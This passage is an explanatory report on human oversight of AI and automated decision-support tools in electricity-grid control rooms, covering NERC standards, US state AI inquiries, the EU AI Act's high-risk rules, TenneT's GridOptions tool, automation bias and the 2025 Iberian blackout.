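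Suppose an operator follows a bad recommendation at 2.05 p.m. and connects two busbars. The grid is still within its limits, but the loss of one line would now cause an overload. The next assessment should find this by about 2.35 p.m., and the operator can reverse the switching. It makes no difference whether the recommendation came from a person, ordinary software or an AI model, because the assessment uses the resulting flows. It also accounts for every other change that has affected those flows, including any that another office approved that morning.

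Transmission operators and reliability coordinators must also analyse whether each next day's planned operations would exceed any limits, using demand forecasts and the list of planned outages. Reliability coordinators also run a process for resolving conflicts between planned outages. A day-ahead analysis can account for a rescheduled outage like E.ON Netz's in 2006 only if companies update it when plans change.

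These checks largely meet two of the four conditions for relying on single reviews, because they include concurrent changes and use a frequently updated model of the grid. They meet the other two less well. Like the N-1 criterion, an assessment is pass-or-fail, so it doesn't measure total risk. Engineers also choose in advance which failures it tests, and these are unlikely to include faults in shared software.

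Changes that alter no flow at first, such as a new relay setting, are harder to assess. The definition of a real-time assessment covers the known status, functions and limitations of protection systems and remedial action schemes, so engineers should include the setting if they know it matters. But the definition does not name many other controls. If the software models a solar plant's fast controls incorrectly, or not at all, the calculation may show the grid as secure when it isn't. The usual calculations show where flows and voltages settle after a failure, so they can also miss oscillations in the first few seconds. More detailed simulations can find these, but they take longer, and ERCOT already has to limit the scope of its real-time studies.

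An assessment can include a switch the operator has already closed, but it normally leaves out the advice the switching model will give after the next failure. If three control rooms use the same retrained version of the model, a flaw in it could lead all three to push power towards the same region on one hot afternoon. The regional coordinator would find the combined loading at its next assessment, which could be too late if the three operators acted within ten minutes of each other.

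Even a single switching action can have effects within seconds, as when the line at Landesbergen tripped just after the switching there. An assessment half an hour later would be too late, so the operator has to simulate the action before carrying it out. If the simulation and an AI model use the same grid measurements, the simulation is only a partly independent check on the model, because a wrong breaker reading would put the same error into both.

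The assessments also depend on software that can fail, as ordinary automation did on 14 August 2003. Alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stalled soon after 2.14 p.m., and the server running it failed at 2.41. A backup server took over automatically but inherited the stalled software and failed 13 minutes later. Meanwhile the regional coordinator, MISO, had no working analysis of possible failures for most of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had switched off its automatic runs to fix a data problem and forgotten to switch them back on. Lines kept tripping while FirstEnergy's operators thought the grid was secure, and the blackout that followed cut off power to around 50 million people.

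NERC's standard TOP-010 now addresses this kind of failure by requiring a separate monitor that warns operators when their alarm software stops working. It also requires criteria for judging the quality of the analysis behind real-time assessments, and a way to show that quality to the operators on shift. If a company used an AI model to speed up the assessment, those criteria should apply to the model's results. They don't clearly apply to a model that recommends switching after the assessment has finished, although bad advice could do as much damage as a bad assessment.

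### What regulators know about AI in use

In November 2024 NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. A white paper is not a reliability standard, so it placed no new duties on companies that install switching models. NERC has continued to work on binding rules through its cyber security standards. *2025-06 Project Update* (Johnson, 2026) describes a further revision, CIP-010-6, which NERC is drafting together with changes to its supply-chain standard. Stricter rules on suppliers could help a utility find out where a model came from, but not necessarily how it behaves on a heavily loaded grid. NERC's draft rules for large data centres treat AI as a source of demand and do not cover the models in control rooms.

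State regulators have started with the more basic question of which AI systems utilities use. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations. The order opened an inquiry, though Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, presents it as an audit. The commission cited the growing dependency on AI as a risk before any utility had reported, so that risk is a reason for the inquiry and not a finding from it.

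The utilities have 60 days to file, so the first reports are due by mid-November. They must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The regulators' concerns include invented outputs, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". Most of the known uses, such as predicting outages, inspecting equipment and analysing drone images of vegetation, are fairly remote from control-room work. National Grid's use of a system called GridCARE to help free up connection capacity for large customers is closer to decisions about the grid's spare capacity.

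WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that utilities must file again every six months, and that officials call the effort one of the first of its kind in the country. Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service called a possible failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure "a new risk category". The commission will use the reports to decide what further regulation is needed.

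The order's definition of an AI system is almost the same as the broad federal one, so the lists could include much ordinary automation. That would help reveal common-cause failures, because a shared fault in conventional software is just as dangerous, but it could also make the lists so long that the few important systems are hard to find.

How much the lists reveal about system-level risk will depend on their detail. If five utilities each report "a tool for switching advice", the commission learns that such tools are common. If the utilities also name the vendor, version and data source, it could learn that all five would fail together. In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned their state's regulator for a similar review that would include third-party vendors. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that they also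 want details of each AI system and its level of human oversight. Even a detailed list goes out of date, though. With reports every six months, the switching model in this example would have changed twice before the next report.

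## The EU AI Act and human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure

A European grid company that bought the switching model would have to follow the EU AI Act. The Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which include some AI used to supply electricity, gas, water and heating. It does not cover ordinary automation, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote.

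The high-risk duties have not started. They were due in August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Grid systems come under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, so their duties now start on 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. The Omnibus did not change the core requirements, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

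Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the latest update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who follow that standard can presume they meet the Act's rules on quality management, but there is no equivalent yet for human oversight. No grid company has had to apply the high-risk rules, so their effect has to be judged from the legal text.

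### When AI on a grid counts as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) sets out three conditions for classifying an AI system in critical infrastructure as high-risk. The provider, usually the vendor, must intend the system to be a safety component. The system must help to manage or operate one of the listed kinds of infrastructure. Its user must be a company that an EU country has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

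Legal 500 reports that by 20 November the European Commission had not adopted a final version of its guidelines on classifying high-risk AI. The guidelines will not be binding even when final. The general part of the draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

Most of the difficulty lies in the term "safety component", which the draft defines as a system that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and so prevents or limits injury or property damage. AI that only informs, supports or optimises does not qualify. A pressure sensor in a water network qualifies, but a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline does not, because separate safety systems keep working without it. Patrol robots in a heating plant also do not qualify if they can only detect problems.

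The third condition can exclude equipment that matters only in large numbers. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same AI system is out of scope when the company using it is not designated as a critical entity. Suppose 200 solar parks of 10 megawatts each run the same trained controller. A common-cause failure could remove 2,000 megawatts from the grid, but if none of the owners is a critical entity, the Act does not classify any of the controllers as high-risk.

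### A forecaster, a switching tool and a voltage controller

A load forecaster is the easiest system to classify. The European Commission lists demand forecasting as not high-risk, because other systems handle the core safety functions. It classifies AI that forecasts imbalances between generation and consumption every 15 minutes the same way. In its draft, the Commission acknowledges that errors in these forecasts could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but it sees no direct link between the system and the harm. However, the accuracy of an operator's security calculations depends on the forecasts they start from, so an indirect link can still be important.

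The switching model only gives advice, so it is a decision-support tool. The draft's examples differ on whether such tools are high-risk. AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability, is high-risk. AI that warns the control room of a coming outage, so that the operator can switch loads in time, is not. The Commission reasons that such a warning only adds to the operator's options and that a false one causes no outage.

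That reasoning doesn't apply well to switching advice. If an operator follows a bad recommendation to connect two busbars, the switching itself can overload a line, as it did at Landesbergen. The European Commission also says that, as a general principle, human involvement does not change a system's classification. A switching model meant to prevent overloads should probably count as high-risk. A vendor might present it as a way to cut congestion costs, which would make it an optimisation tool. But according to Legal 500, a restriction in the terms of use will not be enough to avoid a high-risk classification if the product's overall marketing promotes high-risk uses.

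Suppose that a trained controller adjusts reactive power at thirty substations every few seconds without human approval. High voltage can damage equipment, so the controller would probably count as a system that limits physical damage. A vendor could object that it is not a safety component, because recital 55 of the Act describes safety components as systems that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, and a grid cannot run without voltage control. Under the draft, it also matters whether a backup could prevent the damage. Ordinary relays can disconnect equipment before high voltage destroys it, so the vendor could argue that the relays are the real safety component.

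But those relays protect the equipment, not the electricity supply. If they disconnect forty power stations within a minute, every machine may survive while the whole country loses power. A test that focuses on physical damage gives too little weight to this kind of failure, even though serious disruption to social and economic life is also one of the recital's reasons for the category.

### What Article 14 requires

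Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
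- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer, which here is the grid company.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Analyses risks, tests the system, builds in the means of oversight, writes instructions and carries out the conformity assessment | Appoints overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority |
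| During use | Keeps the risk analysis up to date and collects data on performance | Follows the instructions, monitors the system and keeps its logs for at least six months |
| If the system appears dangerous | Corrects, disables or withdraws it, and informs the authorities | Suspends its use and informs the provider and the authorities |

The provider of an AI system for critical infrastructure does its own conformity assessment, checking the system against the Act's requirements without an outside body. In North America, the reliability coordinator's review of remedial action schemes is more independent.

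Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. An operator could refuse each recommendation from the switching model, but could only watch the voltage controller and stop it if something looked wrong. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of oversight handover. They consider it less demanding than detecting the system's errors, which is less demanding than combining person and machine so that together they outperform either alone.

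Stopping the controller could itself be dangerous. If it stopped at all thirty substations at once, the voltage might change quickly while operators were still working out what had happened. The provider would need a fallback, such as returning control to conventional regulators, and would have to test it on a heavily loaded grid, when operators are most likely to need it. Reversing an output also has limits, because separating two busbars again does not undo a cascade that began a few seconds after they were connected.

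The right to override is also of little use if operators don't feel free to exercise it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes people who hesitate to overrule a system because it may turn out to have been right. The paper also cautions against assuming that a system will hand over control in unusual conditions, since many have no mechanism for doing so. It advises deployers to treat a system as autonomous if people rely heavily on its recommendations. Many of the paper's examples concern decisions about people, such as exam grades and welfare claims, but this advice also suits a control room that accepts nearly every switching recommendation.

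Article 14 covers oversight of one AI system at a time. An operator could fully understand the switching model and still not know that two neighbouring control rooms use the same version.

### Which updates need a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

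| Change | New conformity assessment? |
|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the model as planned, within limits it assessed at the start | No |
| The vendor makes an unplanned update, and the model still meets every requirement | No |
| An unplanned update takes the model's accuracy below the level stated in its instructions | Probably |
| An unplanned update lets the model operate switches itself | Yes |
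| Another vendor's AI system starts to influence flows on the same line | No |
| A large data centre connects nearby | No |

Without the exemption for planned changes, every retraining would need a new assessment, and vendors might leave known errors uncorrected for longer. A well-tested plan could also be safer than a hurried review every three months. The Act explicitly exempts planned changes to systems that continue to learn while in use, provided that the technical documentation described the changes from the start. A vendor that retrains the model in its own offices could rely on the general definition, which also excludes planned changes.

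How much protection remains depends on how the vendor writes the plan. In an invented example, 98% of the model's recommendations at first pass an N-1 simulation, and each quarterly retraining lowers that share by 0.4 percentage points. If the plan allows any update that lowers the share by less than half a point from the previous version, it allows all eight updates in two years. The share then falls to 94.8%, and the proportion of insecure recommendations rises from 2% to 5.2%. If the plan instead sets a minimum of 97%, it blocks the third update, which would lower the share to 96.8%.

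A series of small updates can trigger a reassessment, but only if somebody measures the total change against a fixed level. The Act gives some support for this, because it refers to the initial assessment and requires providers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. An update that takes accuracy below the stated level should therefore count, however small the update is. But the Act's definition of a substantial modification refers to "a change" in the singular, so a vendor might compare each update only with the previous one. The Act sets no numerical limit on drift and does not address headroom on the grid.

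A grid company may also retrain the model on its own data. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that deployers who modify a high-risk system may take on the provider's obligations. Under the Act, they do so if the modification is substantial. The company would then be responsible for the new conformity assessment, even if it bought the model because it lacked the staff to build one.

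The Act will cover a system that enters service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, though it is unclear whether a state-owned grid company counts as a public authority. According to Legal 500, the assessment is made per type and model. A switching model installed in November 2027 could therefore be retrained on new data every quarter and remain outside the Act for years, unless retraining is treated as a significant design change.

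### Several compliant systems on one grid

The events in the last two rows of the table show a larger gap. Both can make the switching model's advice more dangerous, but neither changes the model, so neither is a modification under the Act. Five vendors can each assess their own product correctly, and no rule on conformity assessment requires anyone to assess the five products together.

Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat several AI systems as one if they form part of a more complex system and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. This stops a vendor from splitting a high-risk product into apparently harmless modules, and it also applies to linked AI agents. It would probably not cover products that rival vendors sell to different grid companies if the products' effects combine only through the physical grid.

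The Act also requires providers to keep a risk management process running throughout a system's life and update it with what they learn. They must consider foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include behaviour resulting from interaction with other AI systems. In post-market monitoring, they must actively collect and analyse performance data and, where relevant, examine such interactions. A vendor could then discover that its switching model works badly alongside another company's voltage controller, even though neither product has changed.

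But the vendor would need data from the grid to discover this. The deployer must monitor the model and pass on relevant information, but it may know little about the AI that neighbouring companies use, and it has security reasons to share less. The European Commission notes that confidentiality terms already limit what infrastructure operators disclose to suppliers. A critical entity does not have to tell a vendor that it has that status. Post-market monitoring is therefore likely to work best for faults that show up in the performance of a single product.

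Providers must also report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. After learning of an incident, providers have at most two days to report it if it is such a disruption, ten days if it is a death, and generally 15 days otherwise. A ten-hour blackout is certainly serious, but lawyers could argue about whether it is irreversible. Providers would also not have to report a near-failure in which three AI tools pushed power towards the same region and operators corrected the flows just in time.

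Under Article 82, if an authority evaluates a high-risk system and finds that it complies with the Act but still presents a risk, the authority must require the responsible company to take appropriate measures. An authority that noticed a dangerous combination of compliant systems could use this power, although it would need to know a good deal about the grid. Germany may have an advantage because its Federal Network Agency already regulates the electricity network and, as Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports, will be the country's central supervisor for the Act. In other countries, one authority may receive AI incident reports while another has the detailed knowledge of the grid.

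## Control-room operators who approve AI recommendations

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that operators be able to reject an AI system's advice. Whether they reject bad advice in practice depends on what they can see, how much time they have and how used they are to accepting the system's advice. The best-documented case is GridOptions, a decision-support tool at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a research survey, describes GridOptions as the first tool used in real control rooms to recommend changes to the grid's layout.

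GridOptions, which TenneT's researchers call AI, searches through options using rules and formulas that engineers wrote. It was not trained on data, so in the stricter sense of AI it is ordinary automation. The distinction makes little difference to an operator who has to accept or reject a plan.

### How GridOptions finds a plan

A substation often has two or more busbars connected by a switch called a coupler. Opening the coupler splits the substation into electrically separate parts, which changes the routes that power takes through the grid. This can relieve an overloaded line at almost no cost. The main alternative is redispatch, which means paying some power stations to produce less and others to produce more.

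*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version of the tool for nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where demand to connect solar parks is high. The tool may leave at most three couplers open at a time, but the number of options is still huge. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, by Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), reports at least 19,590 possible layouts in every hour of one day on part of the Dutch grid. A plan picks one layout for each of the 24 hours, so there are more than 10¹⁰³ possible plans.

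GridOptions narrows the choice in stages. It first calculates the line loadings for every layout and hour, with all equipment working and after each single failure. To do this quickly, it uses a simplified method that treats voltage as constant and ignores losses. It then selects layouts that stay within limits for many hours in a row.

Next, the software assembles daily plans. Keeping the same layout avoids switching but may leave a line heavily loaded. The software assigns a penalty to each switching action and to high loadings, then finds the sequence of layouts with the lowest total penalty, much as a navigation app finds the shortest route. Nobody can say exactly how many switching actions a 5% lower loading is worth, so the software repeats the search with many random sets of weights. It also adds the simplest plans, which keep one layout all day.

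GridOptions then groups the plans by the substations they use and picks a few from each group, such as the one with the lowest loading and the one with the fewest changes. About 20 to 30 remain. TenneT's usual commercial software recalculates these with a full method that includes reactive power. No plan is best overall, so the operator has to choose between the trade-offs.

TenneT simplified this process for everyday use because the search took too long to run every evening and operators would have had to understand a new set of plans each day. The first deployed version used a fixed shortlist of plans. Analysts ran the search separately on many past days, discussed new plans with the operators and updated the list perhaps once a month. Each evening, the tool only calculated how the listed plans would perform under the next day's forecast.

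### What the operator can check

The operator starts with the default plan, in which all couplers stay closed. For each hour of the next day, the dashboard shows the highest line loading with and without a failure, and marks high values in yellow or red. If the default plan has too many overloads, the operator can add other plans to the table and compare how many substations each one changes. The operator can also open the results for each single failure in a given hour and a drawing of the switches at each substation.

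Before approving or rejecting a plan, an operator can find out which line would overload, after which failure and at what time. The operator might reject a plan because, for example, a crew is working at one of the substations. Viebahn and colleagues report that relatively simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%, but they do not say how many days this is based on and left the detailed analysis to a later article.

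Other risks are harder to check in the tool. Its calculations use a forecast, and the developers still listed retesting the plans on live measurements as a possible extension, along with limits on voltage deviations and checks of how the grid behaves in the first seconds after a fault. Operators can check some of this in TenneT's evening security analysis, which covers voltages and some other criteria.

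Groeneveld and colleagues point out that a loading below 100% in the simplified calculation does not prove that voltages, stability or protection are acceptable. In 2006, the line from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf tripped at a relay setting that the dispatchers at one end said they did not know about. If a tool's grid model contained a similar error, the table would show no overload and the operator would have little reason to doubt it. *InnOpTEM*, a German research project, developed four other ways to optimise grid layouts and concluded that operators would still need to do extensive checks. The checks it mentions cover busbar faults (which GridOptions does include), short-circuit currents and power that shifts into lower-voltage grids.

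Operators also cannot judge a plan that is missing from the list, so they could judge every listed plan correctly and still pay for redispatch that a better list would have avoided. Groeneveld and colleagues calculated all the best trade-offs for one very congested day, within limits on switching and open couplers. They compared these with the results of an evolutionary search, which improves plans by trial and error. With all couplers closed, a single failure would have overloaded a line in nearly every hour, by up to 44%. The full calculation found plans that removed every overload, some with only one change of layout during the day. The evolutionary search found none of these plans in the 30 minutes it was given. GridOptions uses a different search and was not part of the comparison, but it does not guarantee a complete list either.

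### The test with TenneT's operators

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. All eight finished, although two often needed help, and the average score for task success was 90 out of 100. Three of them then carried out larger tasks freely and rated the tool's usability at 91.7 out of 100 and their workload at zero. The trust score, based on all eight, was 69.2.

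The usability and workload scores are probably a best case. The researchers chose two of the three operators because they had done very well in the first round, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not distort the results. Two of the five researchers also worked for TenneT.

Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that none of the tasks contained a poor recommendation. The test therefore shows that operators can use the tool, but not whether they would catch its mistakes. Even if each of the eight operators had received one bad plan and rejected it, the true rate of missed errors could still have been as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level, because the sample was so small.

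The recordings also showed that operators sometimes skipped the last step, opening the substation drawing, because they already knew the switching actions. This is a sensible way to save time when the shortlist is fixed. But if an update changed one switch in a familiar plan, operators who skipped the drawing could miss the change.

### Projects in California and the Pacific Northwest

The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, is piloting a tool for planned-outage requests. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe a large language model from the vendor OATI that checks new requests for errors, identifies the affected transmission paths and suggests next steps. Staff can also ask which requests could limit a certain path tomorrow. Staff can check the answer because it refers to specific requests and procedures.

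That question covers several outages at once, so it is closer to system-level risk than a review of one request is. But the tool could miss a faulty request among thousands, and staff who relied on it might not check for such errors themselves. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan give no error rates. Behr (2025), in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*, reports that language models did poorly on EPRI's test of questions for grid professionals. Newer models have since replaced the models tested, so the result is weak evidence about current tools.

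Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are working on tools for faster-moving emergencies. According to AZoM, the tools combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of physics, partly because language models can invent answers. One possible use is deciding where to shut off power during a wildfire.

| | GridOptions | California pilot | PNNL and AWS tests |
|---|---|---|---|
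| Type of software | Ordinary automation | Trained AI | Trained AI combined with rules |
| What it does | Proposes grid layouts for the next day | Checks outage requests and suggests next steps | Sorts information and supports decisions in emergencies |
| Who decides | The operator | The operator | The operator |
| Who acts | Operators and substation staff | The owners of the lines and power stations | The person working through the test scenario |

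In all three, the software advises and people act. This arrangement cannot work for every problem the PNNL project is meant to address. A researcher there says people can't keep up with data centres, whose demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds. The tool could help the operator prepare for such a swing, perhaps by keeping more reserve available, but only automatic equipment could respond in time.

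### Automation bias, time pressure and loss of skill

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. FirstEnergy's operators made the second mistake in 2003, when they took the absence of alarms as a sign that the grid was secure.

In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), 80 students monitored gauges in a simplified flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students using the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of them. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it. Trained grid operators may do better, but they also have more years in which to get used to a reliable tool.

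A reliable tool gives operators little practice in spotting its errors. Suppose one daily plan in 200 is bad and eight operators share the evening shifts equally. Each would handle about 46 plans a year and see a bad one about once every four years.

There is little evidence from power grids. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested a method for measuring how people use a neural network that recommends responses to possible equipment failures. They recorded how long the work took, how much the person changed on a simulated grid and which limits the grid still violated. They also tracked heartbeat as a sign of mental effort and used a questionnaire to measure trust. The study used trained AI on a task close to real control-room work, but it had only one pilot participant. It can help researchers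 design a larger experiment, but it can't show how often operators accept bad advice. Wenskovitch and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, rejecting a tool that would have helped.

Time pressure makes checking harder. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) defines the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect at 2.20 p.m. and the switching needed to prevent this takes eight minutes. The operator then has to decide by 2.12. If the alarm comes at 2.05 and the AI tool needs five minutes to calculate a plan, the operator has two minutes to check it.

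Planning earlier gives operators more time but makes them rely on a less certain forecast. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, saw this trade-off in two sessions at TenneT, in which operators explained their decisions aloud as they worked. The day before, operators had time to explore but did not know which lines would overload, while close to real time they knew the problem but had to act quickly. Operators used GridOptions under less time pressure, when they could wait an hour for a result, so the zero workload score is weak evidence of how they would manage with a similar tool in an emergency.

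Operators can also lose skill gradually. They have traditionally worked out solutions by hand and then tested them in a simulation. When an AI tool gives them a list of plans, they still do the testing but get less practice in finding solutions. They would need that skill if the tool failed or none of its plans worked.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of such a loss among doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop. The TenneT evaluation did not test whether operators had become worse at finding solutions without GridOptions. The tool's fixed shortlist might even help operators remember a few good plans,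 but it probably would not help them remember how to devise new ones.

### A season of accepted plans

Operators can judge every recommendation correctly and still miss a change in how the grid is run. In an invented example, a line would reach 110% of its rating after the worst single failure if all couplers stayed closed. A new layout lowers the load to 93.5%, and the operators rightly accept it each evening.

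Over the summer, other offices approve new solar parks and maintenance work that raise the flow on the line by 6%. With the couplers closed, the loading would now be 116.6%. The new layout, which once helped on difficult days, is now part of normal operation. It keeps the loading at 99.1%, so the plan still passes, but the headroom has shrunk from 6.5 percentage points to less than one. If a coupler fails to open, the line could now be overloaded by about 17% instead of 10%.

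TenneT wants to use some of the capacity in this way. Viebahn and Kop's team list more maintenance and new customer connections among the purposes of GridOptions. This may well be worthwhile, because unused capacity also has a cost. But the grid would have come to depend on a different layout through daily approvals and connection decisions, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should.

This kind of change can be hard to see in daily figures. On the day that Groeneveld and colleagues studied, any plan without overloads had to keep the grid out of its standard layout for all 24 hours. Their method counts the hours spent outside the standard layout, but the count restarts each day. It also counts changes of layout within the day, partly because switching wears out equipment and carries a small risk of failure or human error. Hundreds of extra changes over a summer might matter, even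 though one extra change in a day hardly does.

Individual operators also see only part of the season. If eight operators shared a 92-day summer equally, each would approve plans on 11 or 12 evenings. Analysts who update the shortlist are better placed to notice a trend because they examine many days together. But their task is to find plans that work, not to assess how much the grid has come to depend on those plans.

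### Tools that show more and answer questions

Developers could reply that a better tool would solve this problem by showing operators the wider effects of their decisions and answering their questions, instead of giving them a list. GridOptions already does some of this by calculating a plan's effects across the regional grid. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues argue in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that showing operators evidence for and against several options reduces both blind trust and needless rejection. That is plausible, but the TenneT test could not confirm it because the test included no bad recommendations.

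Research on human-AI teaming aims for a two-way exchange between operator and software. In the designs by Koster and colleagues, an operator can fix the layout of one substation and ask the software to optimise the rest. The operator can also test a plan made for one weather forecast against another. After the operator chooses a plan, the software keeps recalculating its effects and sends a warning if the plan stops working well.

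These functions would help with uncertain forecasts and make it easier to question a plan, but they are less suited to slow changes. The proposed display covers only the next 48 hours, so it does not show last month's decisions. In the invented example, the plan worked all summer, so a warning that it had stopped working would come late. Operators can ask anything, but they still have to think to ask how often the same coupler has been open since May.

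Another approach is to build operators' knowledge into the software. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed proposed grid layouts to operators and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into rules for the software. This should remove many impractical suggestions, but the operators were judging individual layouts. They might reasonably approve a layout for one afternoon without meaning that the grid should run that way all summer.

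Leyli-abadi and colleagues also propose "mirroring", in which the software shows people patterns in their own decisions. For example, it might show an operator that they had accepted 58 of the last 60 plans and opened the detailed results for only nine. A similar display could reveal changes in the grid by adding up the hours it had spent outside its standard layout, or by showing how high the loadings would have been without the plans. This would be fairly easy to build, since GridOptions already calculates the default plan for comparison.

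There is little evidence yet on whether such teaming improves decisions. Koster and colleagues based their designs on observations at TenneT and report no test of the new interface with operators. CORDIS, the EU's research portal, describes test protocols from the AI4REALNET project with 12 scenarios and 62 performance measures. The protocols cover trust and workload, and include simulated failures and cyberattacks. A scenario in which every recommendation was acceptable but the headroom slowly shrank would test the limit described here more directly.

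A clear display would also have to reach someone who could act on it. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) describes operators who already have to piece together information from many separate systems. An operator who noticed the trend could only choose among the available plans, pay for redispatch or postpone some work. Planners would decide whether to limit new connections or strengthen the line, and they may never open the operator's dashboard.

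## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Investigators have not linked any AI controller to the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The equipment that failed was ordinary automation, and people did much of the switching by hand. The case matters for the oversight of AI because operators took sensible steps against one problem that left the grid with less margin against another. If an AI tool had recommended the same steps, the operators would have had good reasons to approve them.

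More than 50 million people lost power, and some Spanish regions were without it for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E convened a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, led by two people from unaffected grids. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (March 2026) calls it the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

### Two oscillations and the measures against them

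Spain began the day with few power stations running that could hold the voltage steady. Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish transmission grid, had chosen two generators to do this in the south-west. One became unavailable the night before, and Red Eléctrica did not schedule a replacement. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) found that fewer large voltage-controlling generators were running than at any other time recorded in 2025. Iberdrola and Endesa, two utilities in dispute with Red Eléctrica, paid for the review, which EPRI wrote before the panel's final report came out.

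In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage swung back and forth in two episodes. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and mainly affected Spain and Portugal, with one swing about every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced it to unstable converters, the electronics that connect equipment such as solar plants to the grid, in one area of southern Spain. The second lasted from 12:19 to 12:22, with one swing every five seconds. It followed a well-known pattern in which large parts of the European grid swing against each other.

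Strong oscillations can make equipment disconnect, so operators had good reason to act. They followed a protocol agreed between the Spanish and French operators, reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting transmission lines inside Spain. Some of these lines had been switched off to keep the voltage down.

ENTSO-E's panel considers the measures successful because the oscillations died away. EPRI is more critical. It estimates that the damping ratio, which measures how quickly swings fade, was 1% or less during the oscillations, whereas good practice is at least 5%. At 5%, each swing is about 27% smaller than the one before, but at 1% it is only 6% smaller. EPRI also points out that oscillations had kept returning all morning, which suggests that the operators' measures were not removing the cause. Both assessments can be correct, since the measures could still have ended individual episodes.

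### How the measures raised the voltage

A high-voltage line both produces and consumes reactive power. Its electric field produces an amount that depends on the voltage, and its magnetic field consumes an amount that grows with the square of the current. If losses are ignored, the net production is roughly

BV² − X(P/V)²

where V is the voltage, P is the power flowing through the line, and B and X are constants of the line. Take a 100-kilometre line at 400 kilovolts, with fairly typical values of 0.0004 siemens for B and 30 ohms for X. Carrying 800 megawatts, it produces 64 megavars and consumes 120, so it absorbs 56 megavars from the grid. At 400 megawatts it consumes only 30 and supplies 34 to the grid. Halving the flow therefore adds 90 megavars, which pushes the voltage up.

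Cutting exports had this effect on the lines that had been carrying the exported power. Reconnecting a line has a similar effect. The single line carrying the 800 megawatts absorbed 56 megavars, but if a second identical line takes half of that power, the two lines together supply 68 megavars.

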